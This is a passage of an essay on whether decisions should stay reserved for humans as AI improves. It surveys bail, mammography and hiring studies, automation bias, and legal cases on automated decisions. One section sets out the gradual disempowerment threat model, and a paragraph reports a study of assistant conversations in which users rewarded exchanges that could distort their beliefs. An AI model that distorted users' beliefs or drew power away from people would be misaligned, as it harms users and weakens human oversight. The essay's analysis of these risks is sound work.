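One reason for the loss is that people can overrule a machine when they should follow it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people written statements to judge as true or false, along with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector that was right either 89 or 54 per cent of the time. Participants followed the more accurate version more often, but they departed further from a verdict the more confident it was, especially if the verdict was that someone had lied. Their changes either lowered the detector's performance or made no difference. Loconte and colleagues think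 people overrate their own ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone.

Another reason is double-counting. Suppose a blood test makes a doctor suspect a disease, and an AI that has read the same test also suggests it. A doctor who treats the AI's answer as separate evidence will become too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who make this mistake. If the human and the AI know mostly different things, the pair does best at first. As the AI improves, AI alone eventually becomes more accurate than the pair, because the human's mistake still reduces accuracy while the human's extra knowledge adds less and less. The model assumes that people never learn to use AI better, and Amin and colleagues see such learning as the way to delay the point at which AI alone does better.

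### Judges who overrule risk scores

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what makes a real decision-maker useful, such as years of practice and knowledge of the case. Bail courts are a better test, because judges there often see a risk score and can ignore it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the eastern United States where, between 2016 and 2020, software recommended release or detention for each defendant. Judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not appear less accurate just because they released more people. Because judges received cases more or less at random, the researchers could use differences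 between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and one in ten did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the unskilled judges on demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also overreacted to irrelevant information. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more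 of the low-risk defendants who came before them next. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, charts a drop of about 12 percentage points in their release rate.

The second premise is therefore true of most of these judges, but not all. A court could keep the human final say and lose less accuracy by letting only the judges with a good record override freely. It would first have to measure how well each judge decides, and neither experience nor political affiliation would help identify the skilled ones. But the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

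In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go home on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from an experiment there. The judge saw a risk score and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often, but did not significantly change the rate of errors.

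The researchers also calculated that using the score without a judge would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have committed no new crime if released. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts. Whether the judge or the score is better overall depends on how we weigh the errors. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime, the judge clearly did better. If it is given less weight, the data does not show which is better, and the score did not clearly do better at any weighting they tried.

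The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well the algorithm and the judges told risky defendants from safe ones. In Wisconsin, the score's harsh cut-off hurt its results, and a more lenient one might have done better. But a court that automates bail gets the cut-off along with the score, so the Wisconsin comparison is closer to what would happen if a court switched to that tool. The first premise also fails in Wisconsin, because the tool did not decide better than the judges, and overruling such a tool need not make decisions less accurate.

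### Breast cancer screening

The largest trial of AI in a reserved decision is Swedish. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains.

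Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

This trial compared AI-supported radiologists with unaided radiologists. A radiologist read every image in both groups, so we can't tell from the trial whether AI alone would have been more or less accurate than the AI-supported radiologists. It therefore doesn't prove that a human and a machine together are best, though people sometimes treat it as proof.

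Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. Its radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. The human reader added something here, but the human and the AI had first judged separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a scan with a high enough risk score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had picked it out, so radiologists still decided whether to act on the AI's warnings.

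### Independent judgments

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) turns that separation into a general procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A human and an AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second human decides. Every final answer therefore rests on at least one human judgment that the AI did not influence.

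The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They recombined decisions that people had already made alone rather than running the procedure live, so they could not observe the behavior of a tiebreaker who knows that a colleague and a machine disagree.

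The tree's gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When people who had answered wrongly were shown correct AI advice, they accepted it only 34 per cent of the time. A tiebreaker who had seen no advice sided with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People rejected the bad advice 80 per cent of the time, but the tiebreaker went against the AI in only 47 per cent of those disagreements. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

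Beating AI advice is easier than beating AI alone. If the two humans are equally accurate, with accuracy h, and everyone's errors are independent, Berger and colleagues' formula for the tree is

accuracy = hA + h²(1 − A) + h(1 − h)A

The terms cover the cases where the first human and the AI are both right, where only the two humans are right, and where only the AI and the tiebreaker are right. Rearranging the formula shows that the tree is more accurate than the AI if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of the human's odds. People who are right 80 per cent of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so they can improve on an AI whose odds are below 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent accuracy. People who are right 90 per cent of the time can improve on one that is almost 99 per cent accurate.

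That ceiling is surprisingly high, and the real one is probably lower, because people in the datasets tended to be wrong on the same cases as the AI and cannot correct an error they share. The procedure also doesn't make up for people being bad at the task. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent, and the formula gives the tree only about 70 per cent.

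The tree is also expensive. The first human must work through every case unaided, so the agency saves none of that person's time, and in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, the first human and the AI disagreed and a second human was needed. An agency that adopted AI to get through its files faster would pay for more human work than before. A hospital that already pays two doctors to read each scan could save money by having one doctor and the AI read it, and calling in the second doctor only when they disagree.

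## Reasons for a human decider that do not rest on accuracy

The third premise of the erosion argument is that accuracy is the main reason for reserving a decision. Not everyone acts as if this were true. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, because residents wanted people to make the choice. People found bad pipes far less often. The residents may have had a good reason for their preference, or they may have gained nothing from the less accurate search.

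A reason for keeping a human decider can still apply as AI improves if it would apply even when the machine made fewer mistakes than the person in every kind of case. If the reason for a human to check loan refusals is that the software misreads foreign addresses, it no longer applies once the software can read them.

Some reasons that sound moral also expire in this way. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Taylor needed a correct record, which did not require a human. An automated system that prompted her to explain the discrepancy would have served her just as well and resolved the problem sooner.

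### Huq and Coglianese against a right to a human decision

Huq rejects four grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to treat people as individuals, and wider effects on society.

Huq thinks machines usually make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, and that returning decisions to people does not cure bias. Taylor's case makes the argument from reason-giving persuasive, because only she had the facts that would have corrected the decision. Huq replies that a reviewer who corrects Taylor's decision may still introduce more errors than they fix across all cases.

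The demand for individual treatment is also a weak reason to require a human, because human officials generalise too. A judge setting bail predicts what a defendant will do from what similar defendants have done. Huq allows a partial exception where the state assigns blame for a past act. If a council fined everyone on a street where 90 per cent of residents drop litter, the fine would give nobody there a reason to stop. But most official uses of machine learning in 2020 were predictions, and Huq doubts that individuals can object to a punishment on the ground that it deters badly.

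Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, made by a system that does not rely on flawed data and that respects due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses this in The Regulatory Review and predicts that calls for a right to a human decision may eventually give way to calls for a right to a machine one. Some claimants wait years for an official to rule on their case. On eBay, buyers and sellers can settle disputes through a fully automated tool, and those who use it are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute.

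The eBay example is weaker than it looks, because a trader who dislikes eBay's tool can sell elsewhere, while a benefits claimant has only one state to apply to. The phrase "a right to a better decision" also leaves room for requiring a human decider, because Huq and Coglianese both count due process as part of what makes a decision better. Someone who thinks due process includes a hearing in front of a person can accept that right and still insist on a human decider.

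A more important reply is that Huq argues against an individual right, and a reservation rule need not create one. A law can require human jurors for everyone's benefit, whether or not a particular defendant wants them. Huq grants that human deciders can help spread authority and keep the law open to revision, and calls them a useful though inessential part of institutional design. That alone gives a legislature a reason to pass a reservation rule.

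*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) takes a position between the two camps, proposing an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems. The machine could then make the decision on Taylor's housing, and Taylor could challenge it. Huq's worry about reviewers who spoil correct decisions still applies, but less strongly, because people who know their file is wrong have more reason to complain than people whose file is right.

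### Dignity and being heard

When the state takes something important from people, it owes them a hearing before someone who can understand what the loss means to them. A machine can process what they say without understanding this, so a human should decide.

Supporters often trace this argument to Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea in 2006 when it struck down a law allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the law treated those on board as objects. But the case is an awkward precedent for requiring a human decider, because the court objected to what the state would do to the passengers, and having a person give the order would not have met that objection.

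Psychology provides better support. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites research by Lind and colleagues (1990) in which people judged a procedure fairer if they had been able to speak, even too late to change the decision.

Huq answers that a hearing can be humiliating too. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger goes through your failings in public, ranks you in a few minutes and may dislike you. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, said it was easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decider is partly habit, and that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to our children.

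This is a good argument against bad hearings, and many hearings are bad. Whether it defeats the case for human deciders depends on whether agencies would pay for better hearings. But if speaking helps even when it can change nothing, as the research on voice suggests, a polite listener who never alters a decision would be enough. A rule reserving decisions for humans could then satisfy the argument from voice while surviving only formally. Most people would feel cheated if they learned that their hearing had been a pretence, so the argument needs a listener with real power over the outcome.

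### Accountability and democratic authority

An official who wrongly takes away someone's income can be questioned, fired or imprisoned. None of this can happen to software, so a person should make the decision and answer for it.

However, people can be held accountable for decisions they hardly made. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that European law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. A caseworker who signs hundreds of letters a day may then be blamed for a fault that nobody could have spotted in the time available, while the managers who bought the software escape blame. The accountable person also doesn't have to be the decider. The head of the agency could answer for the software's error rate, much as hospital managers answer for a faulty scanner. That works well for patterns of error, but it is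 less satisfying for a person who asks "why did you do this to me?" and is told that the system is right 99 per cent of the time.

The argument from democratic authority is about who may settle questions of value. Laws leave some of these questions open, such as how much hardship excuses a missed deadline. In a democracy, a person who lives under the same laws and answers to an elected government should settle them. Human discretion also lets a law's aims change over time, according to Huq. A supervised machine-learning tool needs a fully specified goal, while a human at the end of the process can leave those aims partly open.

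Current language models weaken Huq's point, because they can apply a vague standard without anyone first turning it into a number. Caseworkers are not elected either. If a legislature can delegate a choice to officials, it is hard to see why it cannot delegate the same choice to a machine, especially if it publishes the machine's instructions. It can also amend those instructions more easily than it can change the habits of ten thousand officials. This reply is convincing where lawmakers write the instructions and can check that the system follows them. It fails if the answer to the hardship question comes instead from choices a private developer made in training, because nobody voted for those choices.

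### Role-reversibility and mercy

A juror who convicts a neighbour today could be a defendant next year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base a separate argument for human judges on this possibility. They argue that people who judge should be open to judgment by the same process, because this makes a verdict a form of self-rule and gives the juror reason to think "there but for the grace of God". An AI judge never risks prison, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

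In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez defend keeping some judgments human even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". They argue that judges who could be in the defendant's place can show mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If the purpose is to stop people from imposing harsh treatment that they will never suffer, it might be enough for the lawmakers and engineers who set up the AI judge to be subject to it themselves. On this view, democracy needs role-reversibility while judges are human, but may not need it once AIs replace them.

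So the dispute is over whether a judge's vulnerability matters in itself or only for its effects. Good results from AI judges can rebut the argument only in the second case.

Huq adds that nobody is entitled to mercy, so a hope for mercy cannot support a right. A legislature could still keep mercy available without promising it to anyone, and Huq's point leaves open whether it should. A bigger limitation of the role-reversibility argument is that many human deciders are unlikely to trade places with the people they judge. An official who rules on asylum claims will probably never need asylum, and the manager who closes a courier's account may never have delivered a meal. The argument is much stronger for juries than for most of the decisions that legislatures now reserve.

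### Errors that one system repeats everywhere

A more accurate decider can still leave some people much worse off if everyone uses the same one. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers. If each employer's hiring manager wrongly rejects 30 per cent of them, and the managers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. We would expect fewer than one of the 100,000 to get no offer. If all ten employers instead use one program that wrongly rejects only 10 per cent, and gives the same answer about a person every time, 10,000 people get no offer.

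| | Ten managers | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| People whom every employer wrongly rejects | Fewer than 1 | 10,000 |

The hiring program makes a third as many mistakes as human deciders, but it shuts 10,000 people out of work. Because no employer hires them, none finds out that they can do the job. Human deciders offer some protection against this. This reason for keeping them concerns errors, but it doesn't require humans to be more accurate, and it holds until the program makes almost no mistakes.

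Real managers make some of the same mistakes because they share prejudices about accents, surnames and gaps in a CV, so the figure in the left-hand column makes them look better than they are. Employers could also get variety by using several different programs, and they would uncover the fault if they audited the process by hiring a random sample of rejected applicants. The insurance argument therefore supports leaving some decisions to people, but it doesn't support using a reviewer who follows the shared program's advice.

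### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Human deciders may also matter for reasons that don't show up in any single case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems depend on their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want even if no AI seizes power.

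A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, have less need to listen to their citizens. A government also has to keep the loyalty of its soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, and it relies on officials who use discretion when they apply its laws. If AI replaced all these people, the government would lose several practical reasons to care what the population thinks.

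Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement. Firms and states that insist on human oversight would fall behind those that do not, and the gains from automation would pay for lobbying to allow more of it. Elections and parliaments could continue throughout. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes such a process ending with people keeping their votes and formal authority after the actual power has moved elsewhere.

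According to the thesis, one reason to reserve decisions for humans gets stronger as AI improves. When soldiers or tax inspectors make the decisions, the government must persuade them to carry out its orders. If an order is bad, a machine that carries it out accurately does more harm than one that makes mistakes.

This argument does not support every rule that reserves decisions for humans. It bears mainly on soldiers, police, judges and officials with power over other people, since reading mammograms gives a doctor no way to restrain a government. Human staff have also carried out terrible orders. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states run by people have committed genocide, and claim only that such states still depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A human who signs whatever the machine produces offers no resistance, so a rule that keeps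 humans in charge only formally does little to restrain a government.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026), a detailed sociological critique of the thesis, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society that does nothing to stop its own decline. According to Jedlička, they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protest movements and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform, since the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and already regulate AI differently.

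If Jedlička is right, a backlash could produce reservation rules, and they might last longer than the erosion argument predicts. But strikes work because employers need the strikers. The writers had leverage in 2023 because studios could not yet make films without them. The resistance that Jedlička describes therefore depends on leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, so it would have to come early. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment, including one in which events follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out.

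### Chess, tennis and baseball

Sport offers three cases in which machines became better than people at a task, and the people's roles changed in different ways.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human player. People still play chess, and millions watch them. Professionals train with engines, but the rules forbid engine help during a game. Spectators watch grandmasters to see what two people will do under pressure, rather than to learn the best moves, so an engine that finds better moves does not replace the players.

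Tennis line judges, by contrast, were there to report where the ball landed. Once cameras did this more reliably, there was little reason to keep the judges, and Wimbledon dropped them in 2025. During a Centre Court match that year, an operator switched off part of the camera system by mistake, and a ball that landed out was not called. The chair umpire, who was still in charge of the match but no longer made line calls, stopped play and had the players repeat the point instead of calling the ball out.

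Since 2026, Major League Baseball has used a compromise between human and automated calls. The umpire behind home plate still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately appeal to a camera system, whose ruling is final. Each team starts with two appeals and keeps any it wins. In a trial before the 2025 season, teams won about half their appeals. The leagues had also tested full automation at lower levels, but players and club staff preferred the appeal system. Appeals correct the calls that matter most to the players while leaving the umpire to run the game, and they preserve most of the value of a catcher's skill at making a borderline pitch look like a strike.

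This reverses the usual reservation rule. A person decides first, and those affected can then demand a machine's decision. Coglianese expects people to claim a similar right.

Reserved decisions often mix the purposes that sport keeps apart. A manager may have to establish whether a courier delivered late, which is a measurement like a line call, and then decide whether the company should forgive the lateness because the courier's child was ill, which is not a measurement. That second decision also differs from a chess move, because chess players are there to exercise their own judgment, while the courier gains nothing from the manager's enjoyment of deciding. Sports authorities also control their own competitions. A chess federation can ban engines without losing players to a rival federation whose members play better moves, but a bank that bans AI from lending may lose customers to one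 that does not.

### What people want when they know the error rate

Wang and colleagues tested how much people will give up for a human decider. They showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which system they would rather have judge them. Each person made eight choices. The systems varied in six features, including who decided and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected. The researchers varied these features randomly and independently, so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

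| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants whom AI has screened, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
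| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

On average, applicants valued a human decision about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. This counts against the third premise as an account of what people value, because the applicants could see the error rates and many still gave up accuracy to have a person decide.

The experiment also tested whether applicants wanted these features only to catch mistakes. If so, they should have valued an appeal more in a system that wrongly rejected 30 per cent of qualified people than in one that wrongly rejected 10 per cent, but they valued it about the same in both. The advantage of having a human involved did not grow with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points at the lowest rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest.

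But even the best system on offer wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so we do not know what people would choose if AI made almost no errors. Wang and colleagues note that applicants may have doubted that appeals work in a bad system, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than stated. The choices were also hypothetical, and involving a human added no expense or delay.

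Preferences for a human decider also depend on the setting. Wang and colleagues cite a lending study in which adding a human supervisor did not make a decision seem fairer, and another in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

Some people who want a human decider might accept an AI that reasons more like a human and gives explanations they can easily understand. *Position* (2026), a paper on making AI reason more like people, reports a survey that compared AI systems with one another. When the systems were equally accurate, 86.6 per cent of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer one that reasoned like a human, and over half rated easily understood explanations as essential or very desirable. Such an AI would not satisfy people who want a decider who can suffer the same fate as they can.

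People also hand over decisions that nobody has asked them to give up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some, users let the AI judge whether a partner was "toxic", or sent messages it had written for them in personal disputes. Some later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with a moderate or severe potential to do so. These findings suggest that people who prefer human judgment can set that preference aside when an answer is easy to get. They don't show that the same people would accept an AI judge, because the choices were about the users' own lives.

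Even a firm preference may have little effect on employers. Wang and colleagues asked the job seekers in their study to rate, out of 5, the legitimacy of AI hiring and their intention to apply to employers that use it. Legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply 3.24. A company could remove the human from its hiring, lose many applicants' approval and still receive their applications.

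## How a machine's recommendation becomes the decision

A company may keep a person in charge of hiring because applicants prefer it or the law requires it, and still end up hiring whomever its software recommends. The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that advice can become the decision in this way without anyone repealing a rule. This usually happens gradually, as managers make a series of procedural changes that each look like an ordinary improvement.

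### Six steps from advice to decision

An organisation on this ratchet can stop at any step or skip some, but the usual order is this:

| Step | Who gains | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff may consult a score if they wish | Staff get a second opinion | Staff stop consulting it |
| 2. The score appears as soon as staff open the file | Staff read less, and the vendor can show that people use the product | Hide the score until staff record their own view |
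| 3. Staff who depart from the score must write down why | Managers get more consistent decisions | Ask for reasons for agreeing too |
| 4. Managers audit departures but not agreements | Managers check fewer files | Audit a random sample of all files |
| 5. The budget assumes that staff will agree | The organisation employs fewer people | Hire and train more staff |
| 6. Nobody reviews the file, or someone only signs it | The organisation saves most of the remaining cost, and a signature may keep it within the law | A court, regulator or legislature steps in |

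The judge in the Dane County bail experiment was at the first step and was free to read the risk score or ignore it. The judge agreed with the score only somewhat more often after seeing it.

Recruitment software often starts by ranking applicants. A product called Harver scores them on predicted fit and lets employers set a cut-off, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). If a recruiter never opens the files below the cut-off, the software has rejected those applicants, even though a person makes every hire.

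The third step makes disagreeing with the recommendation more work than agreeing. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score in bail cases, and to give a reason for setting money bail for anyone it rated low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their practice when the law took effect, then gradually returned to their old habits. The effect of this step can therefore fade, though judges have no line manager and could satisfy the law with a brief stock reason.

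Employees have less freedom to depart from a recommendation. In 2023 Ross and Herman reported for the news site STAT that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need in a nursing home, and told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. UnitedHealth said the tool did not decide coverage. With such a target, managers notice every time an employee departs from the prediction, but have no reason to check a file where the employee agreed with a bad one.

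The fifth step probably matters most, because it affects even staff who have no bias towards the machine. Suppose a caseworker needs 12 minutes to check a file properly, which allows 40 files in an eight-hour day. The agency then buys software that drafts each decision, and it raises the caseworker's load to 120 files a day. The caseworker can check at most 40 of them and must approve the rest unread. If writing up a departure from the software's draft takes another 12 minutes, each departure leaves time to check one fewer file.

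Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system that flagged mismatches between treatments and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the report.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer profile to decide what help an unemployed person could get. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) attributes this partly to lack of time and fear of supervisors. The profile kept this role until the government scrapped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against the way ministers set it up.

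At the last step, an organisation can drop the human or keep one to sign off on the machine's recommendation. The Dutch privacy regulator said Uber had dropped the human, while a Dutch court said it had kept one to sign off. Keeping someone for this costs little and can exempt a decision from the law on automated decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for saying "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. It draws on work by Green, who argued that oversight policies help agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm.

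### Experiments on following and ignoring advice

Automation bias gives the early steps more influence over the decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent.

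Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for doctors given advice without errors. Like Dratsch's, this experiment compared good advice with bad, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising scores.

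Better AI can make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs, followed its recommendations more automatically and were less accurate than those with the worse one. They may have checked less because checking a better AI finds fewer errors. If checking a file takes 12 minutes and the software is wrong once in 5 files, a reviewer finds an error about every hour. If it is wrong once in 100, finding one takes about 20 hours. The pressure behind the fourth premise therefore grows as the first premise becomes more true.

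But people also ignore good advice, as the radiologists in the knee study and the bail judges in Angelova's city often did. The order of events may explain much of the conflict between the findings. The radiologists in the knee study gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. If the order is the reason, the second step of the ratchet saves staff some reading but also makes them more likely to accept the recommendation. The bail judges don't fit this explanation, since they had the recommendation before they ruled, but nobody set them a target for agreeing with it.

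So premise 4 is right that advice can turn into the decision, and the Polish and Cigna cases show this happening on a large scale. Whether it happens depends on when people see the score, how many files they have and what their managers check, and a legislature can regulate all of these.

### The SCHUFA ruling and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank that reads a credit score and then signs a refusal can claim that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice made that claim harder to defend in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

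The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that this brought credit agencies, as well as lenders, within Article 22. The judgment is about a score for a person's ability to pay that a third party uses to make, carry out or end a contract. The court noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, but it set no threshold for "strongly".

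Under this test, the most accurate scores are the most likely to count as decisions, because a sensible lender relies more on a score the more accurate it is. The lender could weaken the case against itself by having staff depart from the score more often, but if the score is very accurate, most of those departures would be mistakes.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

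Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine was large despite the small number of drivers because the authority based it on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025.

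The regulator fined Uber for having no human review, not for rubber-stamping. An earlier case did concern rubber-stamping. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that humans had reviewed its decisions about a group of drivers, and found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. A regulator can often establish from a system's design that nobody reviewed a decision, but to show that a review was only symbolic, it needs evidence about what the reviewers did.

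European regulators have tried to specify what that evidence should show. Their joint guidelines of 2017 required human involvement to be more than a "token review". In 2025 the Dutch authority proposed requiring reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

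### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, as saying that no worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a robo boss. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", they must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

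Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the human can corroborate the output of an automated decision system (ADS) with data "collected or used to produce the ADS output". The human can instead use outside evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, but the law does not require it, even though corroboration normally means support from a separate source.

The committee analysis of the bill describes a company whose AI cameras penalised van drivers when other cars cut them off. If such a system led to a dismissal, a reviewer who watched the footage would probably see the mistake, but one who only confirmed that the log recorded an incident would repeat it. That reviewer could still argue that the log corroborated the system's output, since the system had used that data.

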